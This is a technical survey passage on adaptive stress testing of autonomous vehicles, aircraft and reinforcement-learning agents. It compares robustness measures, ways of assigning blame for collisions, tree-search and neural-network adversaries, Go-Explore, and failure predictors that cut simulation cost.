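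Closest approach can also mislead. Lee and colleagues measured it as a straight-line distance, but a near mid-air collision requires two aircraft to be within both 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. An aircraft passing 110 feet directly above another does not meet that definition, but two aircraft separated by 490 feet horizontally and 90 feet vertically do, even though they are 498 feet apart in a straight line. An adversary guided by straight-line distance may therefore search the wrong encounters.

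### Temporal-logic robustness

One way to avoid this mismatch is to calculate the measure from the safety requirement itself. *Signal temporal logic* is a formal language for requirements about quantities that change over time. From such a formula, a tester can calculate a path's robustness, the score that falsification tools try to push below zero. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, give the standard rules for calculating it:

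| Requirement | Robustness |
|---|---|
| a quantity is above c | the quantity minus c |
| not A | minus the robustness of A |
| A and B | the smaller of the two |
| A or B | the larger of the two |
| always A | the lowest value over time |
| eventually A | the highest value over time |

One of their examples is the requirement that a car's speed stay below 120 for 30 seconds. A run with a top speed of 80 has a robustness of 40, and one with a top speed of 115 has a robustness of 5. Both satisfy the requirement, but the second is closer to violating it. A run with a top speed of 125 violates it and has a robustness of −5.

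For the two aircraft, with horizontal separation h and vertical separation v, the rules give

robustness = lowest value over time of max(h − 500, v − 100)

The pair that passes with 110 feet of vertical separation now gets 10, and the pair at 490 and 90 feet gets −10, which is the right order. An adaptive stress test can use this value as its miss distance. Corso and colleagues describe another option, which subtracts a multiple of the path's likelihood from the safety measure. It may be easier to optimize, but the tester has to choose how heavily to weight likelihood against safety.

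One weakness of robustness is that it depends only on the worst moment of a run, so a change at any other moment may not affect it. It can also hide progress when a requirement combines quantities of different sizes. If two aircraft are 3,000 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet vertically, the formula takes the larger of 2,500 and 50. Bringing them to the same altitude doesn't change the robustness, so the adversary isn't rewarded for it.

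Zhang and colleagues call this the *scale problem*. In their example, a car must be going faster than 20 whenever its engine turns at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute. At 3,000 revolutions and a speed of 30, the robustness is the larger of 1,000 and 10. Slowing the car to 5 brings it closer to a violation, but the robustness stays at 1,000. Measuring engine speed in revolutions per hour makes the imbalance 60 times worse. Corso and colleagues note that testers can rescale the quantities if they know the range of each one, but they may not know it in advance.

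Zhang and colleagues instead have the search work on one part of the requirement at a time. A *multi-armed bandit* algorithm picks the part by learning which of several options gives the highest reward. The reward is the relative improvement so far. If the engine's robustness has fallen from 1,000 to 900 and the speed's from 10 to 4, the rewards are 10% and 60%, whatever the units. For an "or" requirement like this one, the search measures one part only at the moments when the other is already violated, since the requirement fails only when both are violated at once. They multiplied outputs of their test models by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, and this made almost no difference to their method. The method also did better than Breach, a leading falsification tool, on problems where differences in scale mattered little.

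### Crashes that no driver could avoid

Even a precise measure of closeness doesn't show whether the failure is worth finding. In two of the three situations in the crossing study, the pedestrian was to blame for the collision. Koren and colleagues concluded that these collisions gave the car's designers no insight into how to improve it. They traced the problem to their definition of failure, which included every collision.

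*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* reported a more extreme case, with two cars and two pedestrians. A simulation counted as a failure if the lead car came within half a meter of a pedestrian or the other car. A pedestrian caused all 25 failures the search returned, typically by moving toward a lead car that had stopped well before the crosswalk.

Both driving studies found mostly unavoidable failures, even though their likelihood terms penalized unlikely disturbances. Such a penalty gives a low score to an oncoming car's last-moment swerve, but it helps only if an avoidable crash is more likely than the unavoidable ones. A good driving program makes few avoidable mistakes, so its most likely remaining crash may well be one it could not have prevented.

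### Limits on the adversary

Another response is to forbid the behavior that makes crashes unavoidable. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden criticized adaptive stress testing in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (2020) because pedestrians were to blame for most of the collisions it had found. Their adversary drove a car on a straight highway, and the system under test drove the car behind it. The adversary could not interfere with the follower's sensors, brake harder than 6 meters per second squared, or accelerate at more than 2. Any collision meant that the follower had driven into the car in front.

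The reward was 1 divided by the time headway, with a maximum of 100 and no likelihood term. The time headway is the gap between the cars divided by the follower's speed. Kuutti and colleagues tested two neural networks that both aimed for a headway of two seconds, one trained by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. The table shows the average number of collisions in a training run of 2,500 episodes, for four ranges of the lead car's speed.

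| Lead car's speed (m/s) | Imitation controller | Reinforcement learning controller |
|---|---|---|
| 17–30 | 486.6 | 0.0 |
| 12–30 | 799.6 | 0.0 |
| 17–35 | 315.2 | 1.2 |
| 12–35 | 644.0 | 2.0 |

Over all 100,000 episodes, the imitation controller had 11,227 collisions and the other controller had 16. Neither controller had collided in ten simulated hours of earlier tests with hand-written maneuvers. The imitation controller had looked safer in those tests, because its headway never fell below 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.1 for the other. The adversary exposed a flaw in the imitation controller, which kept accelerating to close the gap when the headway was above two seconds, even if the car ahead was braking.

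The second controller faced its own adversary under the same limits on speed and braking and almost never crashed, which suggests that most of the imitation controller's collisions were avoidable. Kuutti and colleagues argue that every collision they found reveals a weakness in the controller, but the limits alone don't guarantee this, since a permitted maneuver could still leave too little room to stop.

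Looser limits did not always produce more collisions. Letting the lead car slow down to 12 meters per second raised the imitation controller's average number of collisions from 487 to 800, but letting it speed up to 35 meters per second lowered the average to 315. The adversary could still use the original range in both cases, so the drop probably reflects how the adversary learned rather than a safer controller.

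*Robust Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems using Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023) writes such limits as rules in signal temporal logic and ranks them by priority. If the adversary obeys every rule, its reward is the robustness of the system's failure, which is higher for a clearer violation. If it breaks a rule, it receives a fixed penalty for that rule and for every rule ranked below it. The penalty is therefore always larger for breaking a more important rule, and causing a crash cannot offset it.

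Qin and colleagues tested three driving situations. In the first, the adversary drove ahead of a car with adaptive cruise control and had to keep moving forward within the speed limit. It caused the car to come too close in about 55% of episodes. In the second, the adversary merged into the car's lane and had to be ahead of the car when it merged. They note that without this rule it could always cause a sideways crash. With the rule, it caused a collision in 71% of episodes after 106 training episodes and in 76% after 371. In the third, the adversary led the car toward a yellow light and tried to make the car run the red light without running it itself. It succeeded in 64% of episodes, because the car started braking too late and was still in the intersection when the light changed.

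These rules remove the obvious ways to cheat, but someone has to think of each rule in advance. They also apply only to the adversary's behavior, so the adversary can obey all of them and still cause a collision that the system being tested could not have avoided.

### Counting only the system's own faults

The reward augmentation study changed the definition of failure instead. It used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone followed them. The rules define a safe distance in each direction and a proper response when the distance becomes too short. The study assumed no reaction delay and braking at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, so a car traveling at 11.2 meters per second needs 9.1 meters to stop for a pedestrian. If the pedestrian is already too close sideways and comes within 9.1 meters ahead, the car must brake at that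 rate or harder.

The modified reward counts a collision as a failure only if the car responded improperly in more than a chosen fraction of the time steps. The same fraction replaces the miss distance, on the assumption that a car that responds improperly more often is more likely to crash. (The printed formula subtracts the fraction from the reward, which would discourage improper behavior. The stated reasoning requires adding it.)

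The study trained one adversary with each reward and drew 1,000 sequences of disturbances from each adversary. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in most of the collisions. In a typical one, the pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it drove past. With the modified reward, the car behaved improperly at some point in every collision, and in most of them it did so for more than 25% of the run. In one, it did not stop for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

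Some of this change follows from the definition, since the adversary is now rewarded only for collisions that are the car's fault. But the change also shows that such collisions existed and that the original search had mostly missed them. It is debatable whether the car was at fault in this example. It failed to stop because the adversary had added errors to its sensor readings, so it may have responded properly to what it measured. Whether engineers should fix the driving program depends on how realistic those errors were.

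A second modification in the same study gave a bonus, without any rule about blame, for failures whose paths differed from those already found. In the scene with two cars and two pedestrians, this reduced the number of failures caused by pedestrians from all 25 to 15. The other ten failures were relevant. In four, the lead car braked too little for a pedestrian, and in six, the second car followed the first too closely.

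Rules for assigning blame also differ. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark for driving programs, always counts contact with a pedestrian or cyclist as the car's fault. The collision with the pedestrian who walked into the side of a passing car would be the car's fault under this rule, but not under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

### Comparison with a reference driver

*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) checks whether a collision was avoidable, which is a narrower question than who was to blame. It counts a collision as avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds before impact, the car had 5 meters of free space to the side or enough clear road ahead to stop (about 11 meters at 11.2 meters per second). This test is easy to compute but lenient. If a pedestrian steps out half a second before impact, the collision counts as avoidable because the road was clear two seconds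 before impact, even though the car had nothing to brake for then. *Teach-to-Crash* itself calls the measure only "weak evidence" of a weakness that engineers could correct.

In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) replay the encounter with the adversary's path fixed, but replace the system under test with a model of a careful and competent human driver. This standard comes from a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. If the model avoids the collision, the system should have avoided it too. Lee and colleagues' two-simulator reward works on a similar principle, with another collision avoidance system as the reference. Xiao and colleagues applied their test to collisions from their own method, CARS, and from three other generators.

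| Generator | Collisions the reference driver avoids | Time steps with physically implausible motion |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.4% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 73.1% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| CARS, simplified | 45.2% | 27.4% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |

Xiao and colleagues describe CARS as optimizing for collisions that are the system's fault, but their published reward function has no term for the reference driver. It rewards the adversary for approaching and hitting the car, and penalizes elapsed time. Much of the improvement seems to come from how the adversary moves. CARS first learns from recorded traffic and represents each next movement as a mixture of eight bell curves. The simplified version, which uses a single curve, produces about half the share of avoidable collisions.

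The result also depends on the choice of reference driver. The share was 79.7% and 97.1% with two other models. All three models avoided the collision in 73.8% of cases, and none did in 2.2%. The main reference driver can only brake along the original path, so it may hit vehicles that a human driver could have steered around. This limitation matters most where vehicles meet at an angle. When Xiao and colleagues moved the adversary to roundabouts without retraining it, the main driver's share fell to 57.5%. Their tests included only vehicles. They write that pedestrians and cyclists would need their own models of motion and rules of responsibility, so the method does not yet cover the pedestrian crossing.

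## How the adversary learns from past simulations

The adversary uses the scores from past runs to choose better disturbances. It can repeat and refine disturbances that scored well (*exploitation*) or try different ones (*exploration*). Without exploration, it settles on the first failure or near miss it finds, but if it only explores, it makes no use of its results. Adaptive stress testing has mostly used two learners, a tree search and a neural network, which balance exploration and exploitation differently.

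### Tree search over seeds

Lee and colleagues adapted *Monte Carlo tree search*, which became famous through programs that play Go, to simulators that accept only seeds. Each node in their tree is a list of seeds, such as [17, 4], and the root is the empty list. The search stores the number of visits to each node, N. For each seed it has tried at a node, it also stores the number of tries, n, and the average score from that step to the end of the run, Q.

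Each run goes through the same stages:

1. *Selection.* Starting at the root, the search picks one of the seeds it has already tried there, and the simulator moves one step. The search does the same at each node it reaches.
2. *Widening.* Before each pick, the search checks whether the node has had enough visits to justify another seed. If so, it draws a new seed at random and uses it immediately.
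3. *Expansion.* When the run reaches a list of seeds that isn't in the tree yet, the search adds the list as a new node.
4. *Rollout.* From the new node, the search plays random seeds until the run ends.
5. *Value update.* The search goes back through the nodes it visited and adjusts their counts and averages.
6. *Record.* If the run has the highest total score so far, the search saves its complete list of seeds.

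In the selection stage, the search picks the seed with the highest value of

Q + c · √(ln N / n)

Q favors seeds that have done well. The second term is an exploration bonus, which shrinks each time the search tries the seed and slowly grows while the search tries others. The constant c sets the size of the bonus. Suppose a node has had 100 visits, c is 100, and the search has tried three seeds there:

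| Seed | Average score Q | Tries n | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −50 | 60 | 27.7 | −22.3 |
| B | −80 | 30 | 39.2 | −40.8 |
| C | −90 | 10 | 67.9 | −22.1 |

The search picks C, which has the worst average but the fewest tries. This choice depends on c, which has to suit the scale of the scores. If c were 10, C would trail A by 36 points, and the search would almost never try C again.

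After the run, the search updates the average with the new score q:

Q ← Q + (q − Q) / n

This is C's eleventh try, so if the run scores −24 from this node on, C's average moves one eleventh of the way from −90 to −24, reaching −84. C's sum then rises to about −19, well ahead of A's. If the run scores −90 again, the average stays the same but the bonus shrinks, so C's sum falls to about −25 and A moves ahead.

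Widening is necessary because there are far too many seeds to try. If the search drew a new seed on every visit, it would never use one twice, and its averages would each rest on a single run. It therefore adds a seed only while the node has fewer than

k · N^α

seeds, where k and α are constants that the tester chooses. With k = 0.3 and α = 0.5, the limit after 100 visits is exactly three, so the node in the example gets no new seed. On the next visit the limit is 3.01, and the search adds a fourth. The fifth has to wait until visit 178.

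A rollout is a random simulation from the new node onward, and rollouts probably make up much of each path. For encounters between two aircraft, Lee and colleagues used k = 0.5, α = 0.85 and 2,000 runs of up to 50 steps. By the end of such a search, the root can have about 320 seeds, with an average of six runs each. If the search spread its runs evenly, the tree would be only four or five steps deep, and random seeds would fill the other 45 or so. The search instead concentrates on promising branches and gets deeper there, but the best path still usually ends in a rollout. The tree doesn't store rollouts, so the search has to record the best path separately.

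Other studies change the algorithm only slightly. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* evaluates the system under test at the end of each rollout instead of at every step. *Adaptive Sequential Test Planning for Multi-Mechanism Reliability Qualification* (2026) uses the same tree search, with k = 3 and α = 0.5, to choose the stress conditions for reliability tests.

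### Neural networks that output disturbances

*Deep reinforcement learning* replaces the tree with a neural network that represents the adversary's policy. In the crossing study, the network took the current state and returned the center of a bell curve for each of the six disturbances, and the adversary drew the values from those curves. The width of the curves, which training also adjusts, lets the adversary explore.

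Training alternates between playing and updating. The adversary plays a batch of runs with the network unchanged. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights so that disturbances with better results than expected become more likely. The measure of "better than expected" is the *advantage*:

A(s, x) = Q(s, x) − V(s)

V(s) is the value of the state under the current policy, and Q(s, x) is the value if the adversary first chooses disturbance x and then follows the policy. Suppose runs from a certain state usually end with the pedestrian 4 meters from the car, which makes the state worth about −14,000 under the crossing study's penalties. If the pedestrian speeds up slightly and the runs end 3 meters from the car, they score about −13,000, so speeding up has an advantage of 1,000. Slowing down has an advantage of −1,000 if it leads to a distance of 5 meters. The update therefore shifts the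 curve for the pedestrian's acceleration toward higher values.

A batch is a small sample, so a large update can make the policy worse. Koren and colleagues used *trust region policy optimization*, which limits how much the network's output can change in one update. They found that batches smaller than 4,000 made the results vary too much between trials.

After an update, the algorithm discards the batch, because those runs came from the old policy. Corso and colleagues consider this a drawback of such methods, which can need many simulations. Some other learners store past steps and train on them repeatedly. One of these, the deep Q-network, works only if the adversary chooses from a short list of disturbances, but another, soft actor-critic, has no such restriction. In the ship tests by Sitorus and colleagues, soft actor-critic made almost 2 million updates from 10 million decisions, while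 proximal policy optimization made about 49,000 and still did better.

### Tree search and deep learning at the crossing

Koren and colleagues compared the two learners in three situations. A pedestrian started 2 meters from the middle of the car's lane in the first situation and 4 meters away in the second. The third had two pedestrians, one starting 2 meters away and the other 5 meters away on the opposite side. Every pedestrian initially walked straight across at 1.4 meters per second. The tree search used 2,000 iterations, with up to 100 steps per run.

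The table shows the best collision each learner found. A collision's score is the sum of the penalties for unlikely disturbances, so a score closer to zero means a more likely collision. The simulator step counts are the published figures.

| Situation | Tree search: simulator steps | Tree search: score | Tree search: score without sensor errors | Network: simulator steps | Network: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
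| One pedestrian, 2 m | 491 million | −131 | −71 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m | 1.85 million | −38 | −15 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | −161 | −104 | 1 million | −52 |

The network found a more likely collision than the tree search every time. Much of its lead came from the sensor errors. The most likely collisions need almost no sensor error, and the network could learn to output values close to zero. The tree search could only pick seeds, and every seed produces at least small errors, which add up over a run. To show the effect, Koren and colleagues recalculated the tree search's scores as if the sensor errors had been zero. This reduced the gap between the learners from 69 points to 9 in the first situation, and from 109 points to 52 with two pedestrians.

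Seeds caused another problem when there were two pedestrians, because a single seed sets the movements of both. A seed that moves one pedestrian well may move the other in an unlikely way, and the search can't keep one movement and redraw the other. In the tree search's best path, the pedestrian who was not hit suddenly accelerated across the road. In the network's path, that pedestrian turned slightly and then kept walking steadily.

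Koren and colleagues' figures show that the network needed less than 1% of the simulator steps that the tree search did in the first and third situations but 43% in the second, although they write that it needed less than 1%. The tree search figures are also inflated, because Koren and colleagues multiplied the average number of steps over 100 searches by 100, to represent the number needed for confidence in the result. Without the multiplication, the network still needed fewer steps in the first and third situations, by factors of about 6 and 16, but it needed about 43 times as many in the second, where a pedestrian who simply keeps walking gets hit. Even these ratios compare different things, since the tree search count stops at the first collision and the network's count continues until training has converged.

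The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the learning method. The network observed the pedestrian's relative position and velocity and set the disturbances directly, while the tree search observed no states and chose seeds. A tree search that could set the disturbances directly might have found more probable collisions.

Corso and colleagues describe one such method, which divides the range of each disturbance into regions and builds the tree from those regions. The tree explores the regions, and a general-purpose optimizer then looks for the best exact values within them. Optimizers that explore little on their own improved the most when combined with the tree.

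### One network for many starting conditions

Both learners in the crossing study searched from one set of starting conditions at a time. Testers usually want to cover a range of starting conditions, and the number of searches grows quickly. The crossing has five starting values: the pedestrian's position in two directions, the pedestrian's speed, and the car's position and speed. Dividing each value's range into two parts gives 32 combinations, and dividing it into three gives 243.

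The recurrent network in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* can learn to search from many starting conditions together when it receives the starting values as input. Each training run began from a random start, with the pedestrian 2 to 6 meters from the middle of the lane and the car 26 to 44 meters from the crossing. The table compares this shared network with learners that searched from each of 32 fixed starts separately.

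| Learner | Starts or regions with a collision | Average score of the collisions | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 21 of 32 | −193 | −146 |
| Network that sees the state | 29 of 32 | −230 | −139 |
| Recurrent network, trained separately for each start | 30 of 32 | −236 | −126 |
| Shared recurrent network, same 32 starts | 25 of 32 | −148 | −99 |
| Shared recurrent network, any start in each region | 32 of 32 | −134 | −92 |

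The shared network failed to find a collision from seven of the 32 fixed starts, more than either kind of separately trained network. The collisions it did find were much more likely to occur. It also learned faster, converging after about 100 rounds of training, while the separate recurrent networks were still improving after 500. Similar starts call for similar disturbances, so what the network learns from a run with the car 35 meters away also helps when the car is 36 meters away.

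The last row comes from an easier test. For each region, the study tried various starts and kept the best result, so finding collisions in all 32 regions means only that each region contains at least one start from which the network causes a collision. The averages can also be misleading, because they leave out the starts without a collision. The tree search's average excludes 11 starts, which were probably among the hardest.

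The shared network is therefore a good way for a tester to find likely collisions across a range of conditions. If it finds no collision from a particular start, that is only weak evidence that none is possible, because separately trained networks found collisions from more starts.

### Searching without a miss distance

All of these crossing experiments included a miss distance in the score. Some failures have no obvious miss distance. Without one, until the adversary finds its first failure, it can improve its score only by disturbing the system less.

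*Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) tried an algorithm designed for this kind of problem. Go-Explore had set records on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player must complete several tasks before earning any points. An ordinary learner has to repeat all the right early moves by chance before it can try a new later one. Go-Explore instead keeps an archive of the places it has reached, returns exactly to one of them, and explores from there.

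Each entry in the archive is a *cell*. The original algorithm labels cells by the state of the game. Koren and Kochenderfer wanted to treat the simulator as a black box, so they labeled cells by the step number and the latest disturbance, rounded so that similar disturbances count as the same. The archive stores each cell with the sequence of disturbances that led there, and the search returns to the cell by replaying them. If a later run reaches the same cell with a better score or in fewer steps, its sequence replaces the stored one.

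These labels do not use the simulator's state, but they can group very different situations together. If the sensor errors are similar, a pedestrian walking steadily at step 30 belongs to the same cell whether they are still on the curb or already in the lane. The archive keeps only one of these two histories.

Each run starts from a randomly chosen cell. The chance of choosing a cell is proportional to

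v · (1 + 0.1/√(times chosen) + 0.3/√(times seen))

where v is the cell's estimated value. (A small constant keeps the fractions finite when a count is zero.) For a cell that the search has seen once and never chosen, the expression in parentheses is about 4.5. For one that it has seen once and chosen once, it is 1.4, and after 100 of each it is 1.04. Go-Explore thus strongly favors cells it has never started from, and after that the choice depends mostly on value. (The rewards in this study are penalties. If the values are negative, the formula as printed would favor the worst cells, so the program presumably shifts them first.)

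Go-Explore updates its estimate of a cell's value using the best of the cells that follow it, while tree search averages over everything it has tried after a seed. One good continuation therefore counts for more in Go-Explore, even if most of the others are poor.

Koren and Kochenderfer tested three versions of the crossing. In the easy version, the car hit an average pedestrian without any unusual disturbances. In the other two, a collision required unlikely disturbances. Each learner trained for 100 rounds with a batch size of 500.

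| Crossing | Pedestrian's distance from mid-lane | Steps | Miss distance in the score | Tree search | Neural network | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 m | 50 of 0.1 s | yes | collision | collision, the likeliest | collision |
| Medium | 6 m | 50 of 0.1 s | no | collision, the likeliest | none | collision |
| Hard | 6 m | 100 of 0.05 s | no | none | none | collision |

The hard crossing lasts five seconds, like the medium one, but has twice as many decisions. Random pushes cancel out more when they are shorter and more numerous. Over the whole run, they typically change the pedestrian's speed by about 30% less, so a chance collision is less likely. Go-Explore can keep the first part of a useful path and add to it. After adjusting for the number of steps, the collisions it found were about as likely in the hard crossing as in the medium one.

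The network's failure in the medium crossing has more than one possible cause. The pedestrian started farther away than in the easy crossing, and the score no longer included the miss distance, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Tree search and Go-Explore also drew disturbances uniformly from the whole permitted range, which often produces large pushes, while the network drew from its own bell curves. But uniform draws alone can't explain Go-Explore's success in the hard crossing, because tree search used them too and found no failures there.

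### How each learner gets stuck on one failure

In the easy crossing, tree search and Go-Explore barely improved after their first collision, while the network kept finding more likely ones. Uniform draws are probably part of the reason, because they make it easy to find a collision but hard to bring six disturbances close to zero at every step, which the most likely collision requires. Koren and Kochenderfer improved the collisions from all three learners with the backward algorithm (see the next section), which trains a network from points along a failing path.

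A search tree keeps partial paths from earlier runs, and the search can get stuck when a collision raises one branch's average score too much. In the Go-Explore study, a run without a collision lost about 100,000 points, and the exploration constant c was 100. If one of 50 runs through a seed ends in a collision, the seed's average rises by about 2,000 points. After 1,000 visits to the node, another seed tried only once has an exploration bonus of about 260, which is too small to close that gap. Nearly all later runs will therefore go through the branch with the collision and produce variations of it. A larger c would spread the search more widely, but would also use more runs on branches without failures.

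Another option is to reward the search for finding new failures. *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (Li, Deng and Sun, 2026) gives a bonus for collisions that differ from earlier ones and penalizes harsh or unnatural driving. The search controls the steering and acceleration of one vehicle in simulated traffic at four accident-prone places in Hong Kong. With the penalties, 85% of searches found a collision, with an average of 428 different collision paths, compared with 75.6% and 381 without them. Both differences may come from the penalties, so they are not clear evidence that the bonus works.

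Li and colleagues also change the selection rule during the search. Deep in the tree, or once a node and its branches have had enough visits, they subtract the exploration term instead of adding it. The search then favors branches that have done well over many tries over those that did well once or twice. This makes the final path more dependable but reduces exploration, so they use the ordinary rule until then.

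With the algorithms used at the crossing, a neural network keeps its weights but none of the past runs. If it causes one kind of collision early on, the updates make that kind more likely, so later batches contain more of it and the network has fewer chances to learn about other kinds. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) measured a related effect in an adversary that attacks language models. In all 72 updates it examined, the successful attacks resembled each other more than the other valid attacks did, which could steer training toward a narrower range of attacks.

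The shape of the network's output distribution can add to the problem. Suppose a pedestrian gets hit by either speeding up or slowing down, but is safe at a steady pace. A single bell curve can't favor both speeding up and slowing down without also favoring the steady pace between them, so training tends to settle on one of the two.

Retraining the network from different random weights may help, but the network can find the same kind of failure again. *AED* (2025) instead used a language model to write three reward functions, then trained driving adversaries with them to cause collisions on the left, on the right and from behind. Together, these adversaries found more kinds of failure than a method with one handwritten reward function. The improvement depends on the choice of categories, since a reward for hitting the left side of a car does not direct the search toward failures that nobody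 has thought of.

Go-Explore's archive is less likely to abandon other possibilities, because cells that the search has never chosen keep a large bonus. But it stores only one history per cell. If two different collisions pass through the same cell, that cell keeps only the one with the better score or shorter path. A tester who wants to examine both has to save every failing run outside the archive.

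## How unpromising simulations are skipped

Even when an adversary learns what to try next, every run takes computing time, but there are several ways to reduce it. A model that needs little computation can rate the possible cases beforehand, so that the simulator runs only those that look dangerous. The adversary can also run every case but learn only from the moments when a crash was possible. Or it can do most of its searching in a fast, crude simulator and switch to a detailed one at the end.

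### What a failure predictor can save

A *failure predictor* is a learned model that uses little compute to estimate, before a run, how likely the run is to end in failure. Its input is whatever the tester knows in advance, such as the shape of the road or the starting positions.

Suppose a system fails in one run out of 1,000, and a predictor keeps only the 2% of cases it rates as most dangerous. If those cases contain 80% of the failures, their failure rate is 0.8 / 0.02 = 40 times the original rate, or 4%. Finding the first failure then takes 25 runs on average instead of 1,000. The predictor has to rate about 1,250 cases to supply those 25, which adds little time if rating a case is much faster than simulating it. A predictor can therefore be very useful even when most of the cases it keeps are harmless, as 96% are here.

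Training the predictor also takes runs. If it took 500, finding the first failure takes 525 runs in total, and the search is about twice as fast as random simulation instead of 40 times as fast. The training runs matter less if the tester wants more failures. Finding ten failures takes 750 runs with the predictor and 10,000 without it.

A bigger problem is getting enough examples of failures to train on. In 500 runs of this system, the expected number of failures is 0.5, and there is a 61% chance of seeing none. A model can't learn to recognize failures without examples of them, so a predictor for a reliable system needs data from another source.

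### Learning from weaker versions of the same system

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, used records from an agent's training to predict failures of the finished agent. An agent is a program that learns by reinforcement learning, and it fails often at first and less often later. The researchers trained neural networks on how training episodes began and whether they ended in failure. They left out the earliest episodes, in which the agent fails very frequently, and used the last 150,000 for a driving agent and the last 200,000 for a humanoid robot. The networks' input also included how far training had progressed and how much random noise the training procedure was adding to the agent's actions.

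They explain why this can work with a simplified case, in which the probability of failure is a product:

f(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ)

Here x is the starting condition and θ is the version of the agent, so g measures how hard the start is and h measures how weak the version is. If an early version fails 100 times as often as the final one, it supplies 100 times as many failures per episode for learning g. The predictor may get h badly wrong for the final version because that version rarely fails, but an error in h multiplies every start's rating by the same factor, so it doesn't change which start looks worst. Real agents don't follow this formula exactly, and the method depends on weaker versions failing in similar ways to the final one.

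To search for a failure, Uesato and colleagues drew many starting conditions at random, rated them all, and ran only the highest-rated one. If that run didn't fail, they drew a new set. Each set had 1,000 candidates for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid. This adversary chooses only how a run begins.

In the driving test, the starting condition was the shape of a race track, described by 12 numbers, and hitting a wall counted as a failure. In the other test, a simulated humanoid started in some standing pose and had to stay upright. The table shows the lowest, median and highest expected number of episodes until the first failure among five separately trained agents.

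| Search method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 200 / 1,000 / 2,700 | 60,000 / 110,000 / 180,000 |
| Replaying training failures | no failures found | 9,000 / 10,000 / 220,000 |
| Failure predictor | 3 / 5 / 11 | 19 / 33 / 56 |

For the median humanoid agent, random simulation would need more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Training the agent took fewer episodes than that, so a developer who then tested it for as many random episodes as the training took could easily have concluded that it never fell.

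The episode counts leave out the time needed to train the predictor. For driving, random simulation took an expected 2.7 hours to find a failure, compared with 1.1 minutes for the predictor plus 5 minutes to train it, so the whole search was 27 times faster. For the humanoid, the expected time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes plus 70 minutes of training, which is 61 times faster. These times exclude running the recorded episodes, which the developers had already done to train the agent. An outside assessor without those records would have to generate them.

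Replaying the starts that caused failures in training is simpler than using the predictor, and for the median humanoid agent it was about ten times faster than random simulation. But an agent can learn to handle the starts it once failed on and still fail on others. This happened with one humanoid agent and the driving agents, so the search had to fall back on random simulation. The predictor, by contrast, can rate starts that never came up in training.

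The failure rate also depends on the number of candidates per set. Running only the candidate predicted to be most dangerous out of n can raise the rate at most n-fold, and comes close to that only if the predictor ranks the most dangerous cases correctly. The median number of episodes fell further, to 3 for driving and 11 for the humanoid, with ten times as many candidates, and rose to 23 and 173 with a tenth as many.

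### Results on other systems

Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, tried the same selection method on three other agents, which parked a car, made a humanoid robot walk, and drove a car along a track. They also tested their own tool, Indago, which changes one case step by step to raise its predicted chance of failure, rather than picking the best case from a random batch. Its most successful versions start from cases that caused failures in training and change the feature with the most influence on the prediction. Each method chose 100 cases to run in each of ten repetitions.

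| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best of a random batch | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Indago, hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Indago, genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |

The table shows the average number of failures per 100 cases. Hill climbing improves a single case through small changes, while a genetic algorithm combines and changes a population of cases. The gains are much smaller than Uesato and colleagues reported. One reason is that these agents already failed in about 1% of random cases, so no method could improve on random simulation more than 100-fold. The predictors also had less to learn from. The humanoid's training lasted only 6,965 episodes, and the best-of-batch method did no better than random simulation on the humanoid.

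The failures Indago finds may be less typical of real operation than those found by random sampling, because its cases only have to fall within permitted limits, while random cases are drawn from the usual distribution of starting conditions. Indago's failures were avoidable, however, unlike many of the pedestrian collisions in earlier sections. The agents learned to handle the failing cases when Biagiola and Tonella trained them further on those cases.

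In a second experiment, the agents trained in easier surroundings, which left only 17 recorded failures for parking and 13 for driving. Biagiola and Tonella therefore trained a model to predict how close each run would come to a failure, measured for the driving agent by its largest distance from the middle of the track. The model could then learn from near misses as well as failures, much as an adversary can when it is given a miss distance. Using this model led to 3, 12 and 10 failures per 100 cases in the three tasks, compared with 3 in each task for a model that predicted only whether a run would fail.

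Software engineers use similar models for *test selection*, which means choosing the useful tests from a large existing set. Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software*, built SDC-Scissor, a tool that selects tests of lane keeping. Each test is a virtual road, and simulating a drive along it can take several minutes. The tool predicts from the road's geometry whether the car will leave its lane. With a logistic model, 70% of its predictions were correct, 65% of the tests it selected revealed a failure, and it selected 80% of all failing tests. The tool avoided half of the unnecessary runs.

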